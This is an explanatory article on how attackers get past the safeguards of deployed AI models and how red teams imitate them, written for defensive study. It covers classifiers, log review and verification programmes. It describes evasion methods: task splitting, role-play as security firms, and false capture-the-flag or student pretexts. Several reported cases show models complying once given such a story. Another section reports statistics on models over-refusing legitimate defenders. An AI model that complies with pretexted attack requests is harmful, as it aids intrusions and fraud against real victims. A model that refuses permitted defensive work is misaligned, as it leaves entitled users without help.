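# How attackers evade the safeguards of deployed AI systems, and how red teams imitate them

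## The safeguards around a deployed AI model and the people who try to get past them

Companies that offer an AI model to the public surround it with safeguards (also called guardrails), which are measures that stop or detect misuse. Some are part of the model, such as trained refusals. Others are outside it, such as filters on requests and the power to close an account. A threat actor is a person or group that uses or attacks a system for a harmful purpose. Threat actors who meet a safeguard can give up, switch to another tool, or look for a way around it. The best-known way around is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers and governments use red teams, people with permission to attack a system, to find its weaknesses before threat actors do.

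Developers expect each safeguard to fail some of the time, so they stack several, which security engineers call defence in depth. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its stack in some detail. Because Anthropic is describing its own product, its claims about how strong the layers are deserve more caution than its account of how they fit together.

### One request through the layers

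A man might open an account with an AI company and ask its model for code that exploits a flaw in a firm's mail server. He might say the firm has hired him to test the server, and this may well be true, because people do this for a living.

The first layer of safeguards applies before an attacker types anything. For an ordinary account, the provider may have little more than an email address and a means of payment, but it can ask for more before allowing riskier uses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives security professionals looser safeguards in three tiers. Individuals can join only the lowest tier, which is for defensive work. They must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) requires the second tier, which is open only to organisations. An in-house team must confirm that someone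 with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review applicants for the top tier, which covers systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. No tier allows extortion or denial-of-service attacks.

These checks establish facts about an account holder, but not what he will ask for next month, and they fail without any sign when somebody else uses his stolen keys. They can also be too slow or too coarse. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep out foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everybody until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

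The man in the example has an ordinary account, so his request goes to a model that its developer has trained to decline dangerous tasks. The model can use the whole conversation, including whatever he has written about his job, but it usually can't check any of it. A pretext, meaning a false claim about who is asking or why, exploits this weakness.

Classifiers run alongside the main model. They are separate models, usually smaller, that score requests or answers and block or flag those that look harmful. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that set off a classifier, and users were notified of the switch. Classifiers catch some of what the main model lets through. But they too have only the exchange to work from, so they can't check a user's claims with anyone outside it, such as the owner of a mail server the user asks about,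 and they don't have the user's other conversations. If a user divides a harmful project into parts that each look harmless (task splitting), a classifier that scores one exchange at a time may not flag any of them.

Developers review logs after the fact largely because some attacks are visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, state espionage and data extortion campaigns surface only when automated systems can compare many requests. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. By default no employee can read the stored text. A small set of approved reviewers may open it, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. An Anthropic employee quoted by The Stack said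 that odd activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour". OpenAI had described a similar system the day before.

Log review happens after the fact, though, and a company's logs cover only its own service, so they miss any work an attacker does on a rival's model. There are also exemptions for some customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account and sends the flags to the customer's staff. Until it is ready, eligible businesses may use Fable with no retention, although classifiers and enforcement still apply to their traffic, as Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies.

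If the reviewers conclude that the man was breaking into the mail server, they ban his account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a routine in which investigators also work out what methods the actor used and, where the evidence allows, who he is. The company then uses the findings to change its classifiers and policies. These changes probably matter more than the ban, because a banned person can open another account.

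### Where to set the threshold

A classifier gives each request a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it blocks. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model receives 100,000 requests about computer security in a day and that 100 of them are harmful. At a high threshold, the classifier blocks 80 harmful requests and mistakenly blocks 500 honest ones. At a lower threshold, it blocks 98 harmful requests and 10,000 honest ones. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks about 530 more honest requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 18 additional harmful requests would have led to. At the lower threshold, fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful, so a single block is a very poor reason to ban a user.

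A classifier's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests it blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, and expected users to find it frustrating. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic accepted the wide margin on Fable 5 so that it could release the model to everyone.

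The margin has to be wide in computer security because so much of the work is dual use, meaning that it can help both defenders and attackers. For example, a list of software flaws helps whichever side reads it first. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories of use that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended behaviour of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
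| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, moving stolen data out, hiding from security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic has better controls to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as safety margin |
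| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the top row, but it prohibits those techniques because attackers gain far more from them. Some of the distinctions are fine. For example, reverse-engineering malware is classed as benign and debugging it is prohibited, though both can involve the same file and a similar conversation.

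The man with the mail server belongs in the second row, so Fable 5's classifiers should block him whether or not he is telling the truth. The question that separates legitimate from harmful cases in that row is, in Anthropic's words, "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier cannot determine that from the text. The verification programme moves the question to the layer where at least some evidence is available.

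For finding flaws, the border between the second and third rows depends on uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what other available tools allow. If a rival releases a model that finds the same flaws, the task becomes less dangerous to permit, even though Fable hasn't changed. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and social engineering that involve no malware, but other classifiers cover some of these harms.

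A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says this is what happened before the export controls. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor and has since proposed a severity scale for such findings. The company had an interest in that verdict, and the government had at first thought the jailbreak serious enough to restrict the models. Still, comparison with weaker models is the right test of uplift, and outsiders with access to those models could repeat much of it.

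The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's count, but it also flags honest users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

It is hard to tell from outside how much legitimate work a margin blocks. At launch, the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but that average is a poor guide to how often they affect a security analyst. Blocks that looked mistaken also occurred before Fable. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described asking Claude in April for help with the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the programming tool git runs automatically. He received an error message about violative cyber content and an invitation to apply for verification.

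Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. In August it rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should catch, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks for Fable 5.2, released in November, than for Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. These counts can fall because a classifier got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or because someone raised its threshold. Distinguishing between these causes requires the number of harmful requests that got through.

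### Users, outsiders and senders

The man in the example is a user with an account who wants the model to do something its developer forbids. Every layer of safeguards can apply to him.

An outsider can attack an AI system without an account through prompt injection, in which someone other than the user hides instructions in content the system reads. For example, a stranger might email a company whose AI assistant reads incoming mail, and conceal a line in the message telling the assistant to forward the inbox to him. The user is the victim of this attack, so an identity check would rightly let the user through, and a ban would punish the wrong person. The defence must come from a model that treats the email as material to read rather than as orders, classifiers that spot the planted text, and limits on what the assistant may do without asking.

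Other attackers, such as spammers and advertisers running scams, need to get past an AI filter. They want the model to misjudge what they send, not to give them information or do work for them. Refusals are irrelevant to them because the filter is itself the safeguard. Researchers have long studied a closely related problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model misjudge them. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that over a decade of work on image classifiers has brought little progress in robustness. Jailbreaking overlaps with filter evasion, since a user who jailbreaks Fable 5 also has to fool a filter.

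### Who the attackers are

Sorting threat actors by their goals and resources is useful because a safeguard that stops one kind may not stop another.

State groups work for a government. They seek secrets, lasting access to other countries' networks and sometimes sabotage, and they have salaried specialists who can try again after a failed attempt. They are also the main reason for caution in biology. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

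Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to try to get past its safeguards. Their budgets are limited, so slowing them down and raising their costs helps defend against them. If a jailbreak costs more than it earns, a criminal who is after money has reason to go elsewhere.

Influence firms sell persuasion, often through fake accounts or invented news outlets. They mostly need large amounts of ordinary prose in several languages. Very few of their requests need to look harmful on their own, and none need to trigger a cyber classifier. Hacktivists attack for a political cause and want publicity, so defacing a website or knocking it offline may be enough. Their skill varies enormously. Lone users act out of curiosity, a grudge or something worse, with a subscription and their own spare time. Because they start with the least, a model's help could expand what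 they can do more than it would for a state group.

The labels are rough, since a government can hire criminals or an influence firm. Some actors fit none of them well, such as those who, according to Anthropic, have made large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities and train competing models on them.

### Red teams and adversary emulation

A red team can search for any failure, by any method, and count every forbidden answer as a success. Or it can practice adversary emulation, which means copying the goals, resources and methods of a particular kind of threat actor. A team that emulates a small criminal group works with the money, skills and patience such a group would have, and it succeeds only if it gets something the group could use. A jailbreak matters little if a web search would have been just as useful to the group.

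Emulating attackers is standard practice in conventional computer security and much rarer in AI. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. The AI papers reported no planning stage before the attack and no scanning of the surrounding system, while no cyber red team in the review had exploited an AI component. They criticize AI testers for focusing on the model, ignoring easier ways to achieve the same goal and pursuing small increases in the rate of successful attacks. Real attackers target the weakest part of a system, which may be ordinary software. The paper acknowledges that other researchers think AI differs enough from software that borrowed procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

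Open-ended search is still worth doing because it will find some failures that no threat actor has used yet. Much of the published testing of Fable 5 is open-ended. Before launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Over 1,000 hours of work produced none, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first window. In another test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could rewind whenever a classifier blocked it. Anthropic calls most of those tasks simple and unrepresentative of real use. The test is useful for judging how hard the classifiers are to beat, but much less useful for judging what a criminal with one paid account could do, since he cannot rewind and each block gives the people reading the logs another reason to ban him.

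## How anyone knows what real attackers do

A red team can imitate only the attackers it knows about, and attackers rarely publish their methods. The public evidence comes from AI companies' logs, victims' networks, and files that attackers left exposed. AI companies have by far the most data, but they choose what to release.

### The 832 banned accounts

The largest count is in Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods cyberattackers use. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's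 tactics.

Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Four in five misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Conventional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Because this score adds them instead, someone who has built working malware still scores high even if investigators know of no victim. However, the scores only rate how worrying a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

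The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work. They point to a shift towards tasks that are useful only inside a victim's network. Looking up the network's accounts became 8.9% more frequent and automated data theft 6.2% more frequent, while tool development fell by 12%. They concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk.

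Anthropic's classifiers help decide which accounts it catches, and they also feed into the risk score. Better detection of live intrusions would therefore raise the share of risky accounts even if attackers had changed nothing. The shift in techniques can't settle whether attackers changed their behavior, because the same detection system found those techniques.

The way the team chose the accounts also affects the figures. From the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, the team picked 832 because it had enough detail to map what their users did. The study doesn't give the size of the full set. An account closed after two messages leaves little to map, so the sample probably leans towards busy users, and the median of 16 techniques is probably too high for banned accounts in general. The team also counted each account as one actor, though a group can hold several accounts, and an attacker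 using a stolen key may look like the customer who owns it.

The study found "defence evasion" in the behaviour of 84.4% of the accounts. In ATT&CK, the term means hiding from the victim's security measures, not getting past Claude's safeguards. The study contains a lot about what these people wanted from Claude but almost nothing about how they got Claude to agree.

Technical skill and the number of techniques used are weak guides to an attacker's overall risk, which matters to red teams choosing whom to imitate. Both correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, where 1 would be a perfect match). The highest-scoring actor, a suspected state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry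 out successive stages of an attack with little supervision.

### Case reports from AI companies

Case reports give more detail but cover far fewer actors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Testers can learn from them what attackers can do, but not how common a method is, even if it appears in three of nine cases.

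The report also says none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models, apart from one distillation case, and it mentions the strong safeguards on them. The near absence of cases is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the public had access to Fable 5 for less than three of the nine months, and part of that time fell under the June suspension. Investigators may also need months to piece a campaign together.

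An AI company can see an influence operation earlier than a social media company, which usually sees it only once the posts are circulating. Anthropic can see the operation while the people running it are still planning it and writing the material. But it can't see what happens after the material goes out, and for that it relies on public research, press reports and data from other platforms.

OpenAI, which has published threat reports since early 2024, has run into the same limit. The February 2026 edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that threat actors combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model.

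Google can see somewhat more of what attackers do because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) updated an analysis from that January. Four more editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. The September edition drew on Mandiant's investigations, misuse of Google's Gemini models and activity in cybercrime communities, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous*.

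Mandiant's investigations start from the damage, so they can involve any AI model, including one whose developer noticed nothing. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from the September edition, in which an attacker planned, built and ran a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours from a victim's own cloud servers. Mandiant misses other attacks, though, because it sees only victims who discovered the break-in and called for help.

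The September edition also said that Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. The November edition, published ten weeks later, reported one. Google's analysts had found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed test server. According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, it compared versions of web software from before and after a security fix, worked out what the flaw had been, then wrote the attack and launched it. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* says that the November edition covers the third quarter of the year, which had only three weeks left when the September edition appeared, so the framework may well have been running by then.

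Anthropic, however, described in its own September report systems of several AI agents that attacked multiple victims for hours or days with minimal supervision. Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since Anthropic adds that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. The rest may be because the two companies observed different activity. Google can report only what it sees, so a red team takes a risk if it rules out a type of attacker because Google has "not yet observed" it.

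All of these publishers have a motive to favour dramatic cases. AI companies want to look vigilant without making their products look dangerous, and Google announced a new security product in response to the November findings. I see no reason in this to doubt that the cases happened.

### Logs from the attackers' side

Talos, the network company Cisco's threat research group, published a different kind of evidence in August 2026. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a log of the user's prompts on the machine that runs the assistant. Talos collected what it calls a significant corpus of these logs from people it believes were misusing AI, and from some whose work looked legitimate. It doesn't say how it obtained the files or how many it has.

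The material varies widely between cases. One Portuguese-speaking operator left 64 sessions. A Chinese-speaking one left only two, but the assistant took more than 4,200 actions in them. For a French-speaking credential thief, Talos found no conversation, only his standing instructions to the AI, the resulting tools and their output.

Logs like these can record each turn as a user argues with a model, which company reports mostly leave out. They can also record what happened after a refusal. Talos saw one actor switch to an uncensored model to finish a job that another model had refused, while the company behind the first model would have seen only that his requests stopped.

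Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection and that most actors got past them with simple claims, such as saying they owned the target. It found no elaborate technical tricks. But Talos gives no figure for "most", and its sample includes only people whose logs a security company obtained. Although Talos describes some of them as highly capable, attackers careful enough to use elaborate tricks may also delete their logs, which would keep them out of the sample.

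Intent is also hard to establish. In several cases that looked like security testing, Talos couldn't tell whether the person had a real client or had invented one to get the model to comply. If the client was real, the model was right to help and no safeguard failed.

### Why there is no success rate

Calculating a success rate for evasion requires the number of attempts and the number that worked, and none of these sources has either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company catches 800 malicious accounts in a year and that its safeguards stopped 600 of them before they got anything useful. The other 200 succeeded for a while, so the success rate looks like 25%. But the company's records would be the same whether another 200 accounts succeeded unnoticed, which would make the true rate 40%, or 3,200 did, which would make it 85%.

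Lists of banned accounts can also err in the other direction and make evasion look more successful than it is, because they may omit people who ask once, are refused and leave.

Published cases are a worse guide to what real attackers do than raw records, because they mostly cover people who succeeded for a time and then got caught. Investigators have little to write about when an attempt ends at the first refusal, and they can't write about an attack that nobody detects. Even within one case, success can be hard to define. Talos describes a man who used a model to build a tool for knocking websites offline. The model's objections grew firmer, but only after it had written the basic tool.

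Companies could roughly estimate how many threat actors they miss by comparing lists of the ones they have caught. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and checking how many turn up in a second. If two companies' lists barely overlapped, there would probably be many more actors on neither. However, the method assumes that all actors are equally easy to catch. Careless ones are more likely to end up on both lists, so the estimate would be too low.

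Uplift is also hard to measure from these sources. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth, but nobody can watch the same group run the same campaign without AI.

### Turning a case into a record

A red team can learn from a published case how one attacker behaved when a safeguard got in the way. Recording every case in the same fields makes cases comparable and shows where evidence is missing. Six fields are enough to start with: the actor, the goal, the safeguard encountered, the class of tactic, the outcome and the strength of the evidence.

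In one influence operation described in Anthropic's September report, a Russian-speaking person in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce pro-Russian and anti-French material for a local radio station and to manage its staff. Claude objected twice, with different results, so the case needs two records.

| Field | Record 1: scoring staff | Record 2: accusing real people |
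|---|---|---|
| Actor | Local coordinator of a Russian state-directed influence operation | The same |
| Goal | Score employees' articles partly on politics, to decide whom to keep | Name real individuals as militants, to draw security action against them |
| Safeguard met | Claude flagged the political weighting | Claude refused |
| Tactic class | Rewording in neutral terms | Changing the framing, to anonymous sources |
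| Outcome | The actor kept the scoring | Claude did not comply with the original request; what the new framing produced is unclear |
| Strength of evidence | Anthropic's summary of its own logs | The same |

With a single entry for the whole case, a tester would have to record it as either a success or a failure, and would leave out half of what happened. In the first record, Claude "flagged" a problem, which may have been only a warning. A tester who writes "refused" in the third row makes the safeguard sound stronger than it does in the source.

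The evidence is stronger for some facts than for others. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, independently confirmed who the people in the network were. Anyone in range could hear the radio station. The link to a branch of Russian foreign intelligence is Anthropic's assessment, and only Anthropic has seen the exchanges with Claude. A careful tester therefore grades the fields separately when they come from different sources.

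Some fields will stay empty. Anthropic doesn't say how many times the actor tried each request or how long it took, so a team imitating this person has to choose those numbers itself and say that it did. For the French-speaking credential thief in Talos's collection, "safeguard met" has to be marked "unknown" rather than "none", because no conversation survives. "None" would mean that the model received the requests and didn't object.

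In the Bangui case, Anthropic first identified the network through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, not through either of the two exchanges. A test that covered only Claude's answers would leave out the part of the defence that closed the account.

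## False claims of permission, ownership and purpose

The coordinator in Bangui got around one of Claude's objections by describing the work differently. Many attackers instead change how they describe themselves, saying that they own the server, that its owner has hired them, or that the work is an exercise.

### Why a pretext works

Someone who asks a model for code to attack a mail server may be a criminal or a tester hired by the server's owner. Both can use identical commands, and the model has only the user's word that the owner agreed. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may plan to fix them or to break into somebody else's system, and the word "my" doesn't prove ownership.

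A model trained to ignore all claims of permission, ownership and purpose would have to treat a hired tester and a burglar alike, either helping both or refusing both. Most developers want their model to help the tester, so they let it give some weight to context, but an attacker can supply false context as easily as a professional can supply true context.

### What attackers have claimed

Google provides the clearest comparison of a model's responses before and after a false claim of purpose. A China-linked actor asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on an already compromised system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The actor then claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a contest in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. This time Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group,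 the actor seemed to learn from this and began many later requests with the contest story, including some about phishing and web shells (scripts that give an intruder remote control of a web server). Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, says this went on for several weeks.

Such contests usually last a day or two, so anyone comparing the account's requests over a month would have had good reason to doubt the story, even though no single exchange showed it was false. Google doesn't say whether it caught the actor this way. It says the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant. It also says it has since strengthened its classifiers and the model to refuse this kind of help, which presumably means more refusals for real contestants too.

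Gemini refused requests from an Iranian state group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros while the group was researching custom malware. To get around the refusals, its members claimed to be students finishing a university project, or said they were writing a paper or an international article on cybersecurity. Google doesn't report how often each story worked. The group exposed the address of its control server and the encryption key when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained both. Google used what it learned to disrupt the wider campaign.

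The expert personas in the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's tracker are harder to interpret. A group called UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or as an expert on compiled software. It also told a false story about auditing an embedded device, the kind of small computer found inside a router. Only the story is strictly a pretext, because giving the model a role doesn't involve lying about the user. Many honest developers do it because they think it improves the answers. Google describes the practice as a form of jailbreaking but doesn't say that Gemini had refused the same questions without the persona, so the persona may have got past a safeguard or may just have produced better research.

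In the largest known operation to use a false pretext, the operators simply said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

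Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. But the group also split its work into tasks that each looked legitimate, so nobody can say how much the invented employer achieved by itself. The role-play did delay detection, but the group's sustained activity eventually triggered it. At the attack's peak, the group's software was sending thousands of requests, at several operations per second. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

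One case in Talos's logs shows much more of the argument between attacker and model than these reports do. A man who ran bulk email wanted to know which addresses in a collection of tens of millions still worked. He planned to send real messages, disguised as a privacy-policy update from a social site called Tubely, and see which ones arrived. When he asked about legality, the model gave a good first answer. It replied that customers of the shopping site BigBasket, who made up one of his lists, had never joined Tubely, and it called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He disputed the legal points, and the model partly conceded but kept its main objection, that the subject lines implied a relationship that might not exist.

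Then he said that Tubely had once had about 50 million users. The model inferred that the addresses were Tubely's own and completely reversed its position. Its new answer was that the recipients were Tubely users, the subject lines were accurate, and "the ethical question evaporates". It explained away the awkward names of the lists by suggesting that staff had used them to label batches of exported data. The man had never said so, and elsewhere in the logs he described the lists as separate outside audiences.

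The model could have resisted this claim without any identity check, because the list names it could already see suggested the claim was false. It failed to weigh the claim against that evidence. People had also complained online between 2009 and 2011 that Tubely took members' address books and sent invitations to everyone in them, so even a genuine Tubely list might have been full of people who never signed up.

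A Russian-speaking fraudster in the same collection saved a note in his assistant's memory that all his targets were "pre-approved", so he didn't have to repeat the claim in later sessions. The Chinese-speaking operator whose assistant took more than 4,200 actions described his work as a capture-the-flag contest, though his targets included live surveillance-camera services.

Models didn't always accept these claims. Several asked for evidence, such as a written scope for the test or a link to the company's bug bounty programme (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws). Asking for a link is sensible because a public programme states what outsiders may test. Private contracts are harder to verify because a forged scope document looks much like a real one. The models were also inconsistent. With one Portuguese-speaking operator, the AI required written authorisation before it would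 run an exploit against a production website, but in other conversations it went ahead with password attacks after he said the site was his.

### Testing with matched pairs

These cases show that models sometimes comply after a false claim, but not how much difference the claim made. An attacker who gets an answer has no reason to check whether the model would have given it anyway. A red team can measure the difference by writing each request with and without the claim, changing nothing else, and sending each version to the same model in a fresh conversation. Someone who doesn't know which version produced which answer then marks each answer as compliance or refusal.

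In an invented example, a team does this with 200 requests. The model complies with 24 of them when the user makes no claim and with 82 when the user says he has permission.

| Invented results for 200 pairs | Complied with the claim | Refused with the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied without the claim | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Refused without the claim | 62 | 114 | 176 |
| Total | 82 | 118 | 200 |

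In 134 of the pairs, the claim didn't change whether the model complied. The model answered both versions in 20 of these pairs and refused both in 114, so they can't show whether a claim raises or lowers compliance. Of the other 66 pairs, the model complied only when the request included the claim in 62, and only when the request lacked it in 4.

The standard way to analyse such a result is McNemar's test. If the claim had no effect, any change between the two versions would be chance, and each of the 66 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other. That is the same as tossing a coin 66 times, so a split near 33 to 33 would be normal. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as 62 to 4, in either direction, is about one in 50 trillion. A quicker approximation squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

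(62 − 4)² ÷ (62 + 4) ≈ 51

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The tiny probability shows only that the rise in compliance is unlikely to be due to chance. Compliance rose from 12% to 41%, an effect of 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 36 points. A team should report both the probability and the size of the effect, because with enough pairs even a two-point rise would be statistically significant.

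In a matched pair, the team compares the model's responses to the same request with and without the claim. This matters because a model may answer nearly every question about how to read a log file but almost no requests for ransomware. If the team added the claim to one set of requests and left it off a different set, the first set might get more answers only because it had a few more requests that the model would answer anyway.

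The arithmetic also assumes that the pairs are independent. Two hundred pairs generated from ten templates contain much less information than two hundred independent pairs. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so it helps to run the version without the claim twice and count how many answers change with the same wording. Another useful control replaces the claim with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to check whether adding any text has an effect.

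A team that wants to imitate the China-linked actor needs to make the false claim only after the model refuses, as he did. A fair test compares this with repeating the request without the claim, because some refused requests succeed on a second try. Without that comparison, the team would credit the pretext with all of those successes.

A large, well-measured rise isn't necessarily a failure. If the 200 requests are dual-use tasks that the developer wants professionals to get help with, the model should help more when the user claims to be a professional. The result then measures how much one unverified sentence changes the model's behavior, and the developer has to decide whether that is too much. Results are easier to judge when the developer forbids the work whoever is asking, as with ransomware, because a claim of permission should then change nothing. The same is true when the conversation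 already contains evidence against the claim, as the bulk-mail operator's did.

### When the claim is true

Most people who claim permission in the course of security work may well be telling the truth, and refusing them does harm. This is the problem with the obvious remedy, which is to train models to distrust such claims.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied people whose claims were true. The 2,390 prompts came from a US collegiate competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers, so these users were roughly what the China-linked actor pretended to be. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of the prompts. The rates were much higher for some of the most useful work, at 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses in a computer's configuration.

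Claiming to have permission didn't help the students. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, against 11.6% of the rest. The two groups contained different requests, though, and students may have been more likely to explain themselves when asking for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues therefore had the prompts reworded to remove the claims and tried the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate mentions of authorisation with jailbreaks.

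The second comparison is better, but its evidence is limited. The published rates imply that only about 135 prompts contained such a claim, so the fall amounts to around 11 answers, and the paper doesn't report how many answers changed in each direction. According to the paper, the researchers reworded the prompts that had been refused. If they left the others alone, the rate could only go down, and some of the drop would be ordinary variation between attempts. In the one example they print, the reworded prompt still says that the tool is for a "cybersecurity challenge", so the rewording didn't fully remove the stated purpose. Their automatic method of detecting refusals also overcounts them. It labelled half of a sample of 200 answers as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%.

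It is still surprising that prompts with these claims were refused more often in the competition, given how much the claims helped the attackers in Google's and Talos's reports. The models are different, and some of the field cases are two years newer. The field cases also involve only people whose pretext worked at least for a while, whereas the competition data include everyone. The students' prompts were single messages, while several of the attackers kept arguing. A red team shouldn't assume it knows whether a claim will make a particular model more or less likely to refuse, so the test above counts lopsided splits in either direction.

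Campbell and colleagues add that safeguards burden defenders more than attackers, because an attacker can choose a model without them while a company's security staff generally can't. This is only partly right, since the groups that Google and Anthropic caught lied to mainstream models and so probably thought those models worth the effort. The claim that safeguards burden defenders is easier to accept. Nick Biasini of Talos told IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that somebody in the middle of an incident can't have a model refusing to help. He also said it was hard to see a way to support red teams and keep criminals out. Refusals are an even bigger problem for an automated defender, which may not be able to rephrase a refused request as a person would.

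### Checking the claim outside the conversation

AI companies have responded with trusted-access programmes, which base access on what the company has checked about the account rather than what the user says. OpenAI started one in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the effect with a request for code that demonstrates a published software flaw. The ordinary model declines. With trusted access, the same model writes the code but won't run it against a live target. A more permissive model, which OpenAI offers to a smaller group under stronger verification, will do so. Neither request contains a claim of permission. The response depends on the account's level of access, so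 a pretext in the prompt makes no difference.

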